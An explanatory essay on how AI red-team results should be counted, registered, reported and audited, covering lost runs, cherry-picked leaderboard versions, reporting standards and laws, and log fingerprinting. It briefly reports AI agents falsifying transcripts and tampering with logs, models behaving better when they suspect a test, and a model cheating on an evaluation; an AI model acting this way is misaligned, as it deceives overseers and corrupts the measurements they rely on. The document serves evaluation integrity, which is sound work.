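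METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them to make it look as if they had run a different command. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, and an unknown share ended early. Anyone reporting a score from such a test should state how many runs were affected, how they detected this, and the score with and without those runs. Otherwise, readers might mistake a collective effort to cheat for thousands of separate measurements of ability.

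Red-teamers more often face a milder problem in which a model behaves better because it suspects a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any mention a model makes of this suspicion, and warns that a model may be suspicious without mentioning it. Suppose Model A wrote that it might be under test on 60 of the 100 goals, and attackers reached none of those. They would then have reached 4 of the other 40, or 10%. This wouldn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better, because the 60 requests might have been easier to recognise as harmful, but readers would still want to know about the difference.

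### Choosing among whole tests

A developer can count every run in a test and still mislead readers by leaving out other tests. Suppose it tests ten versions of Model A, each on its own 100 goals, and attacks on every version have a true success rate of 8%. The lowest of the ten results will be about 4% on average. Suppose the developer publishes only that result, and tests Model B, which has the same true rate, just once. Its report would typically show about 4% for A and 8% for B, although the two are equally vulnerable.

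Stopping a test early has a similar effect. If the developer checks after every 20 goals and stops as soon as the observed rate is below 5%, a model with a true rate of 8% has about a 31% chance of passing, compared with 9% if the test always runs to 100 goals.

Chatbot Arena, an AI leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, provides some evidence of selective reporting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of their models there and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

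They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that submits several versions and keeps the highest score benefits from this random variation.

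Estimates differ on how much a model's leaderboard score rises when its developer tests several versions and publishes only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give inconsistent figures, about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. Arena's point about new votes holds for a leaderboard that keeps collecting them, but a finished red-team result keeps the gain from selection unless someone tests the chosen version again on new goals.

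A published score may come from a different model than the one released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on the leaderboard, and users noticed that the public version answered quite differently. Meta had labelled the tested version as experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public one.

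Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several unreleased versions privately, but a score collected before release now stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Developers could adopt both rules for red teaming by retesting the version they select and finishing every test they start. They should also disclose how many versions they tested and the result for each.

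### Registering a test in advance

Readers can spot missing tests more easily if the developer files a dated copy of its test plan before testing, in a place where any later change would be noticed. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration may cause this by reducing selective reporting, although more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

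Running another AI test often costs little, which Vaccaro thinks makes registration more necessary, though some researchers think it makes registration pointless. Vaccaro's simulation measured anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of models, instructions and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only some of the combinations could have supported almost any conclusion. Publishing the code for the final test would not reveal the unreported combinations.

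Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a full procedure for registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do | Example for Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | State the purpose, the target and what a successful evaluation would achieve | Find out which model better resists requests for help with fraud |
| 2. Design | Choose and justify the methods and the analysis | 130 goals, 50 attempts at each, and a rule for every kind of lost run |
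| 3. Plan | Write the plan, collect comments and register it | File it with an outside auditor |
| 4. Data collection | Run a pilot, record any changes and then run the full test | Try the system on practice goals first |
| 5. Analysis | Do the planned analysis and check anything unexpected | Calculate the rates and the bounds for missing goals |
| 6. Conclusions | Report the findings and explain every departure from the plan | Publish the flow diagram with the results |

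The phases follow CRISP-DM, a standard procedure for data-mining projects. Carro and colleagues also drew on software testing, where testers plan tests before running them and pay attention to how systems fail. Preregistration comes from psychology and other experimental sciences. Evaluators may keep the registered plan private or show it only to a trusted outsider, and they may remove sensitive details. Red-teamers can therefore register their counting rules without publishing any attacks.

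Carro and colleagues applied the procedure to one hypothetical case and, after the fact, to five existing studies, one of which searched for prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods. In three of the six cases, they stopped at the registration stage. The exercise shows that red teaming can fit the format, but not whether registration would change what a developer tests or reports.

Software can enforce some of these commitments. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers' program only started an experiment if the plan was identical to the registered copy. One of their 15 planned runs failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, they recorded that they would treat the run as missing if it failed again. It did, and they left the gap in the results. They should ideally have set this limit before the first attempt, but readers can see when they set it.

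Registration can't stop a developer from running a test in secret and registering it afterwards as if it were new. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that the main data collection has not begun. Researchers could still lie, but an auditor might find the earlier runs in the log. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan, because a team that has already finished the test can't easily make the changes the reviewers request.

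### Leaving room to improvise

A team can register in advance how long its specialists will work, what they may access, what counts as a success, when the test ends and how it will treat lost runs, without scripting its attacks. Red-teamers would have a good argument against a script, because they learn from each answer and follow up whatever looks promising, so they can't plan their best attacks.

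A plan can also include decisions that depend on early results. For example, the developer could commit to adding two specialists if the first six reach fewer than 2 of 40 practice goals. If the plan has to change in other ways, the report should explain the change. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a registered study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, discloses that one of its two coders did a job that the plan had assigned to an independent third reviewer. Without this disclosure, readers would not have known about a change that some might consider a weakness.

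Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't suit purely exploratory work or very short deadlines. A team looking for any serious failure can skip registration and label its findings exploratory. If it later wants a rate for an attack found this way, it can register a new test on fresh goals.

For Model A, the developer could report the following (the details are invented):

> On 6 May we filed our counting rules with the outside auditor who holds our pass rule. We planned 130 goals for each model. On Model A, technical errors stopped 12 of them. We reran these, as planned, and 11 finished, none with a harmful answer. The judge gave no readable verdict on another 8 answers, so two fraud investigators read them and found 3 harmful. Our staff had called 10 more goals invalid after seeing the verdicts, which broke our rules. An investigator who had not seen the answers agreed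 about 6 of them, and we removed those for both models. We restored the other 4, one of which attackers had reached. In total, attackers reached 8 of 123 goals (6.5%), or 9 of 124 (7.3%) if we count the unfinished run as a success. In April we tested two earlier versions of Model A on 100 other goals each, and attackers reached 7 and 9. After the main test, a specialist found another successful attack, which we list as exploratory and exclude from the rate.

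The original figure of 4% left out half the successes. With them included, Model A fails the 5% pass mark, even under the lenient rule that uses only the observed rate.

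## What current standards, codes and laws ask for, and what published reports disclose

The developer of Models A and B disclosed the goals it lost and the earlier versions it tested, though current rules would probably not have required it to. Researchers and governments have written several standards, codes and laws for reporting AI tests, but the detailed ones mostly cover benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and nobody attacks it. The laws mainly concern catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so a test of ordinary fraud requests would probably fall outside them.

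### STREAM

The closest equivalent of the CONSORT checklist in AI is STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies while writing it. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): the dangerous ability and the threat that the test concerns, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
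- Test construction and grading (9): the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how the testers created and checked the grading criteria. Three of the nine apply only to human graders and three only to AI graders.
- Elicitation (3): the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to bring out the model's full ability.
- Performance (3): summary statistics, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions.
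- Baseline (5): who else took the test and how well they did or, if nobody did, the reason and some other point of comparison.
- Interpretation (5): the overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements.

A single test normally has one kind of grader and one kind of baseline, so at most 23 of the criteria apply to it. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it contains all the minimum elements, and fully satisfies it if it also contains most of the additional ones. Developers can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if they include an attestation from an independent party, such as a government institute, that has seen those details.

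McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could easily extend STREAM beyond chemical and biological benchmarks to subjects such as cybersecurity, but they treat red teaming as a different method and leave it out.

Much of STREAM would suit a red-team report with small changes. The number of questions would become the number of goals, the AI grader would become the judge, and the baseline would become the success rate for the same requests sent without any attack. But a benchmark has no attacker, so none of the 28 criteria covers who devised the attacks, whether the attacks adapted to the target, or whether the developer had trained the model on them. A red-teamer could satisfy every criterion and still publish Model A's 4% without disclosing that nearly all the public attacks had failed because A had been trained on them.

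The criterion on safeguards also needs a different reading for red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model can look less dangerous than it is if the developer tests it only with safeguards on, because someone may later find a way past them. This is a good reason to switch safeguards off when measuring what a model knows. But a red team testing what customers can make the product do has to leave them on, and ideally reports results with safeguards both on and off.

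McCaslin and colleagues also describe Audit Cards, a format that Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025. It covers the circumstances of an evaluation, such as limits on computing and access to data, and any independent review, such as peer review or an audit trail. These items would be more useful to readers in a red-team report than in most benchmark results, because attackers with little access tend to find fewer weaknesses.

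### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, the comment period ran until 31 March, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial draft in July. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University noted that the draft concentrates on model capabilities and urged NIST to cover other properties in the final version, including robustness, which is close to what red-teamers measure.

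The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July that explicitly excludes red-team testing, even simple automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The guidance is probably the closest thing to an official international view, because the network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

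Several of its recommendations would improve a red-team report anyway. Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on and, if they tried to bypass them, how and with what result. They should compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. They should also keep full logs from the tested model and the judge, and record the settings they tried and discarded.

One of the network's recommendations would need changing for red teaming. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model, and the network advises them to do this on separate questions from those used for the final result. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test. Red-teamers should likewise develop attacks on separate goals from those used in the final test. But the developer of Models A and B had only 600 fraud requests,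 so the suggested split would leave 120 to 180 for the final test, too few to distinguish reliably between true rates of 4% and 8%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute numbers matter more. When successes are rare, most of the goals should go to the final test.

After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed evaluators should explain their methods, choices and justifications, and describe each evaluation separately. The members had not settled what information to withhold or how flexible a report template should be.

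Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of a series of posts by network members, discusses adversarial testing, which the network's guidance does not. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who may need the full findings to fix the model. It also recommends that evaluators normally disclose the automated judge's instructions and version, how far people checked its verdicts, a confidence interval, and their own relationship with the developer.

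For jailbreak tests, the Canadian advice is to describe the data and setup in general terms but withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could help someone misuse a model. This is sensible, but a developer could interpret it too broadly. For example, a cautious lawyer might withhold the number of attempts per goal because it is part of the protocol, although it is of almost no use to an attacker. A standard for red teaming should therefore list the items that developers may not withhold on these grounds, such as counts, error rates and pass rules.

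An international standard on red teaming, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, is also in preparation. The catalogues of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia and Germany's DIN both list it as an approved work item that began in April 2025. Its planned scope includes procedures for "documenting and reporting red teaming findings", and a related ISO draft on text-generating systems builds on the red-teaming standard. Because the standard has to apply to every type of AI system, it may describe reporting only in general terms. If so, testers will still need a more specific list for each kind of target.

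### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes furthest of the legal texts. It helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models have applied since August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives developers a strong reason to sign.

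Signatories must write a model report before they put a model on the market. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe the tests, "how the model evaluations were scored", how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. These requirements are broad enough to include red-team results on systemic risks, but they do not mention attempts per goal, attack provenance or a judge's error rates.

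The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives this report "without redactions" unless national security law requires them. For the public, signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary contains "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial details. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety evaluations. A high-level summary will rarely be enough for anyone outside the AI Office to compare two success rates.

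The AI Office also gets "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from showing only flattering transcripts, but five is a small sample for red teaming. If attacks succeeded on 4 of 100 goals, with one transcript for each goal, five random transcripts would have an 81% chance of containing no successful attack. The AI Office would need 52 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more, and developers must add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But a regulator who relied on the minimum would usually learn nothing about how the model fails or whether the judge scored the attacks correctly.

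The Code is ahead of the medical checklists in covering how long a finding stays valid. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Developers must update the report if, for example, the model gains new tools or new developments undermine the evaluations. A new class of attack that defeated the tested safeguards would surely count as such a development. A developer must normally send the AI Office an update on its most capable models every six months, with a changelog.

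The Code is less exact about statistics. Its glossary says developers may show that an evaluation is valid by using large enough samples, calculating statistical power, keeping test data out of training, or reporting how often human graders agreed. These are good practices for a red team, but the Code offers them as examples, so developers can choose among them.

An appendix sets standards for the tests themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating what a model can do and that match the capabilities of the people who might misuse it. So a developer worried about well-funded criminals can't rely on a list of old public jailbreaks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must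 also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and has been in force since January 2026. Unlike the EU Code, it requires the main report to be public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that large developers must publish "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model", the results, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps taken under the company's own safety framework. A developer can meet this requirement by including the information in its system card.

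A large developer must also assess the catastrophic risks of models it uses internally. The public does not see these assessments. According to the California Legislature's description of the bill, the developer sends summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The amendments also exempted false or misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

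SB 53 probably leads developers to publish more without making the published figures easier to interpret. Suppose a developer tested two models on requests concerning catastrophic risks and reported rates of 4% and 8%. The duty to publish "results" would not require it to disclose how many attempts were made at each goal or how often the judge was wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets two tiers of duties, and the heavier tier requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing risks (Davis Polk, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning the Act with California's law.

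For red teaming, the more promising part of the Act is the regulator it creates. The Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to the April 2026 analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It is unclear whether the office will use that power to specify what a test report must contain.

### A consolidated checklist

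The first column of this table lists the disclosures a red-team report needs. The other columns show how far each scheme requires or recommends them for the tests it covers. "Partly" means the scheme covers only some of the item or mentions it only as an example, and a dash means the scheme has nothing specific on the item.

| Disclosure | STREAM v1 | Network guidance | Canadian advice | EU Code | SB 53 |
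|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** exact version, settings, instructions and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **Target:** safeguards that were on, and any fallback model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| **Target:** success criterion, definition of an attempt, and counting rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| **Provenance:** who or what made the attacks, when, and with what time and access | – | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
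| **Provenance:** whether attacks adapted to the target, and which ones the developer had already seen | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| **Provenance:** who wrote and checked the goals, and the success rate without any attack | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| **Judge:** type, version and instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| **Judge:** missed successes and false positives for each target, from human labels | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
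| **Samples:** numbers of goals, attempts, attackers and runs, with an interval | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| **Samples:** number of successes on each goal | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| **Thresholds:** the result that would change the decision, and when the developer set it | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| **Thresholds:** the decision, fixes, retests and objections | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
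| **Exclusions:** goals planned, started, completed, judged and counted, with reasons for losses | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| **Exclusions:** other versions, attacks and whole tests that the developer ran | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |

A developer can fill in the checklist by giving the page that covers each item, as authors do with CONSORT. The developer should enter "not done" for anything it did not do and "withheld" for anything it withheld, naming the outside party that checked the withheld details. Readers can then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

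The row on the judge's errors shows how a developer could follow a scheme and still mislead readers. Four of the five schemes call for some comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones, but none requires separate rates of missed successes and false positives for each model. The developer of Models A and B could have reported only that its judge agreed with people on most answers, and readers would not have learned that more than half of the answers flagged on Model B were harmless.

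The model's prior exposure to the attacks is almost as neglected. The EU Code comes closest, listing the exclusion of test data from training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid. The network advises evaluators to document problems and any reruns, but no scheme in the table requires a full account of how the planned goals were reduced to those counted.

SB 53 has the emptiest column, although it is the only scheme in the table that is itself a law. It is reasonable to keep details out of a statute, because legislators can't easily revise it when testing methods change, and a rule that specified 50 attempts per goal might soon be outdated. The Canadian post also warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming and limit innovation. But a law can leave the details to a regulator or a technical standard, which experts can update more often. New York's new office could set those details,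 and the planned ISO document could give it something to refer to.

### How three reports scored on STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed available, so typical reports at the time probably disclosed less. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have been following it.

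For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because time was short, but all three researchers discussed it afterwards.

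Together, the three reports fully satisfied eight of the 23 criteria, partly satisfied another eight, and did not satisfy the remaining seven. These totals combine the best practice from all three reports, and the figures for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on a set of longer biology questions. The highest counts for any one test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The criteria differ in importance, so these counts do not measure the reports' overall quality.

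The reports often omitted different things. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI's and Anthropic's gave the scores of human experts. Each company could have improved its report by adding something a competitor already published.

Leaving out a comparison can change how alarming a result looks. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found it somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it still gives readers a much better idea of what the scores might mean.

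No report met the criteria for example questions or for full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested factual recall or the ability to plan. Developers may have worried that examples would help attackers or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed, which would reduce both risks. A red-team report could publish one attack goal in the same way.

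Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others might score some items differently, and that three reports from one season may not represent current practice. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What a larger database shows

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader survey of ordinary benchmarks, combining about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software collects information that sources have already published, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It shows readers what is missing but assigns no grades.

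For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and for 93.9% it lacked the temperature. Records of AI agent tests never included the evaluation's plan or limits. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, and none linked to a preregistered plan.

Developers appeared to disclose less than outsiders. Ghosh and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both groups had published results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such gaps to omissions in the public record, but their software may have missed settings that a developer had published in the middle of a long PDF. An average of 0.0% makes this more likely. The figures are better evidence of how hard the settings are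 to find than of how often developers disclose them.

Disagreements are also hard to detect, because only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for chance, which could explain some of these differences, while different settings could explain others.

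The Evaluation Cards software traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, so that readers don't confuse two results with the same label. A similar record for attack success rates would be especially useful in red teaming, where one developer might use "ASR" for a best-of-1 result on fraud requests and another for a best-of-50 result on weapons requests.

### Red-team results in newer reports

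Reed and colleagues did not score red-team results, but the consolidated checklist covers them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has entries under three of the checklist's headings: target (the snapshot, settings and safeguards), provenance (the automated attacker's access) and samples (the counts of attempts and successes).

To compare these figures with the "robustness score" in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, a reader would need matching entries for the attacks, the counting rule and the number of attempts.

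Developers have precedents for the remaining rows. OpenAI described the mistakes its grader made on Claude models, Anthropic reported its judgment on its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and METR treated the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in three different ways.

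## Checking a report: records, access and confidential details

A developer could fill in every row of the checklist and still publish a wrong number, by accident or on purpose. Only comparing the report with the records would reveal the error. An auditor of the test on Models A and B could do this in six steps. The order matters because re-reading transcripts can take days, and that time would be wasted if they came from the wrong version of a model.

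| Step | What the auditor does | Records the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the target system | Compares the versions in the log with those in the report and those on sale | Model and filter versions, instructions, settings and tools, stored with every attempt |
| 2. Match the counts | Counts goals, attempts and successes, and looks for gaps in the numbering | A numbered, timed entry for every attempt, and the account's usage records |
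| 3. Re-score transcripts | Has people judge a sample without seeing the original verdicts | Full transcripts, the success criterion, and the judge's version, instructions and raw verdicts |
| 4. Re-run attacks | Repeats a sample against the same target system | The exact attacks and settings, and a working copy of the tested version |
| 5. Recompute the figures | Calculates every published rate and interval again | The result of each attempt, and the code for the analysis |
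| 6. Check exclusions and dates | Compares the report with the plan and the pass rule | The dated plan and pass rule, every later change, the time and reason for each exclusion, and a list of other tests |

Comparing message counts in the log and the usage records can expose tests the developer left out. The log for Model A should contain 5,000 attempts of up to five messages each, or at most 25,000 messages. Suppose the usage records show 40,000 messages over the same nine days. The 30 goals the developer dropped could account for up to 7,500 of the extra messages, and the developer would have to explain the rest. Usage records are valuable for this check because the report's writers usually don't control them.

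Re-running attacks is harder. According to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, assessors usually repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and they often can't get them. Even with both, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

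An auditor therefore has to estimate beforehand how often a genuine result should repeat. On Model B, nearly all the successes came from nine goals on which about 89% of attempts succeeded. If the auditor re-runs 20 of those successful attempts with the same judge, about 18 should succeed again. On Model A, successes were spread across many goals, each with a low success rate, so only one or two of 20 might repeat even if the log is genuine. Eighteen repeats on Model B still wouldn't prove that the original verdicts were right, because the judge had misclassified many harmless warnings as successes and would probably do so again.

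If the developer has withdrawn the tested version, the auditor should say that nobody could re-run the attacks. Running them on the current version would test a different target system.

### What a clean sample can miss

Suppose a log contains 2,080 attempts, and the judge marked 80 as successes and 2,000 as failed attacks, for a reported success rate of 3.8%. The auditor can easily read all 80 successes, but reads only a random sample of 60 failed attacks and agrees with the judge about all 60.

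The 95% upper limit for a test with no successes works here too. With no mistakes among 60 answers, the share of the 2,000 that were really successes could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

That is about 97 of the 2,000 attempts. With 97 more successes, the true rate would be 177 out of 2,080, or 8.5%, more than double the reported rate.

| Failed attacks re-read, with no mistakes found | Missed successes that remain possible | Highest plausible success rate |
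|---|---|---|
| 60 | 97 | 8.5% |
| 150 | 40 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 600 | 10 | 4.3% |

A developer with a 5% pass mark would need an auditor to re-read about 300 failed attacks before missed successes looked unlikely to change the result. If the auditor found even one missed success among the 60, the upper limit would rise to about 7.7%, or 153 attempts. The formula slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a large part of the log.

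The calculation works only for a random sample. Auditors will also want to check the answers most likely to contain mistakes, such as the longest ones or those that scored just below the judge's cut-off. They should report these results separately, because the mistake rate among the most suspicious answers is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

### What to publish, share and withhold

An auditor needs to see everything, including details the public doesn't need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from tests of biological risk, including red teaming, into three tiers. Most of this scheme also applies to other kinds of red teaming.

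| Who sees it | The Forum's examples | What this could mean for a red-team report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations | All counts, the counting and pass rules, the judge's error rates, testers' hours, dates and classes of attack |
| Trusted parties, such as government agencies and known researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results | The full text of the goals, and the log with any working attacks removed |
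| The developer and others who need the information to act | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Attacks that still work |

The Forum allows the tier to depend on the results. If a test shows that a model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum advises against publishing the model's name. This protects the public from attackers, but it also skews the public record, because readers will learn the names of models that did well but not of some that did badly. The Forum partly addresses this by allowing details of a weakness to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months. A developer could also announce immediately that it is withholding a result and give the date when it will publish the result.

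Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter deadline. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the developer about serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, before publishing them. If the system is already public, Transluce then publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of behavioural problems such as sycophancy, since publicising them may help customers choose a safer product and do little for attackers.

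Transluce may also withhold some attack texts from the developer so that it can check whether a fix works on attacks the developer hasn't seen. This is a good way to avoid the problem with figures like the "over 99%" for Fable 5, which measure success against a known technique. But a confidentiality agreement can override parts of the policy, so readers of an evaluation need to know what the evaluator signed.

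Withholding details can conflict with readers' other needs. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, publishes only summary statistics because developers who knew the score on each task could train their models to do better on those tasks. Readers of a red-team report need the number of successes on each goal, but the report could satisfy both needs by listing those numbers without identifying the goals.

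### What an attestation should contain

STREAM gives developers credit for withheld details if an independent party attests to having seen them. The value of that attestation depends on what the party checked. METR (2025), reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, read the unredacted version and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly, and that the public version marked them accurately, so readers could tell where text had been removed.

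METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more limited. It notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed both reports could easily assume that the two reviews had the same scope.

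For Models A and B, an auditor might write (the details are invented):

> From 1 to 5 July, two of us had access to the run logs, goals, attacks and usage records for both models. We matched all 10,000 attempts to the logs and recomputed every published figure. We re-read all 600 answers that the judge had flagged, and 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers for each model. We could not re-run attacks on Model B, because the developer had withdrawn version 2.7.0. We read the 20 attacks whose text is omitted from the public report, and they match the published descriptions. We did not check how many hours the specialists worked. The developer paid us a fixed fee and could correct factual errors in this statement, but could not change our conclusions.

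The admissions about Model B and the specialists' hours make the statement more useful, because readers can see which claims still rest on the developer's word.

### Proving that a hidden file has not changed

Auditors often arrive months after a test, and by then a developer could have edited the log or the pass rule. A **cryptographic hash**, often called a fingerprint, can rule this out without revealing the file. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. If the method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string.

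The developer computes the file's fingerprint as soon as the file is final, then publishes the fingerprint or sends it to an outside party that records the date. When the auditor receives the file, they compute the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the file has not changed since that date.

If a file is short or predictable, someone could work out its contents from the fingerprint. For example, if the file contained only "pass mark: 5%", anyone could compute the fingerprint for every likely pass mark and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

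For a run log, the developer can include each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. Deleting or changing an early attempt would then alter every later fingerprint, so the final one would no longer match the copy that the outside party holds.

Fingerprints don't show whether the original file was true or complete. A developer could submit fingerprints of ten pass rules and later reveal only the one that suited the result, so the outside party should number what it receives and tell the auditor about all of it. Some AI agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test tampered with logs, and a fingerprint taken after tampering wouldn't reveal it, so the program that writes the log has to run somewhere the tested agent can't reach.

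### What redaction cost readers of METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the clearest recent case of an outside check whose evidence readers mostly can't see, though it did not involve red teaming. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

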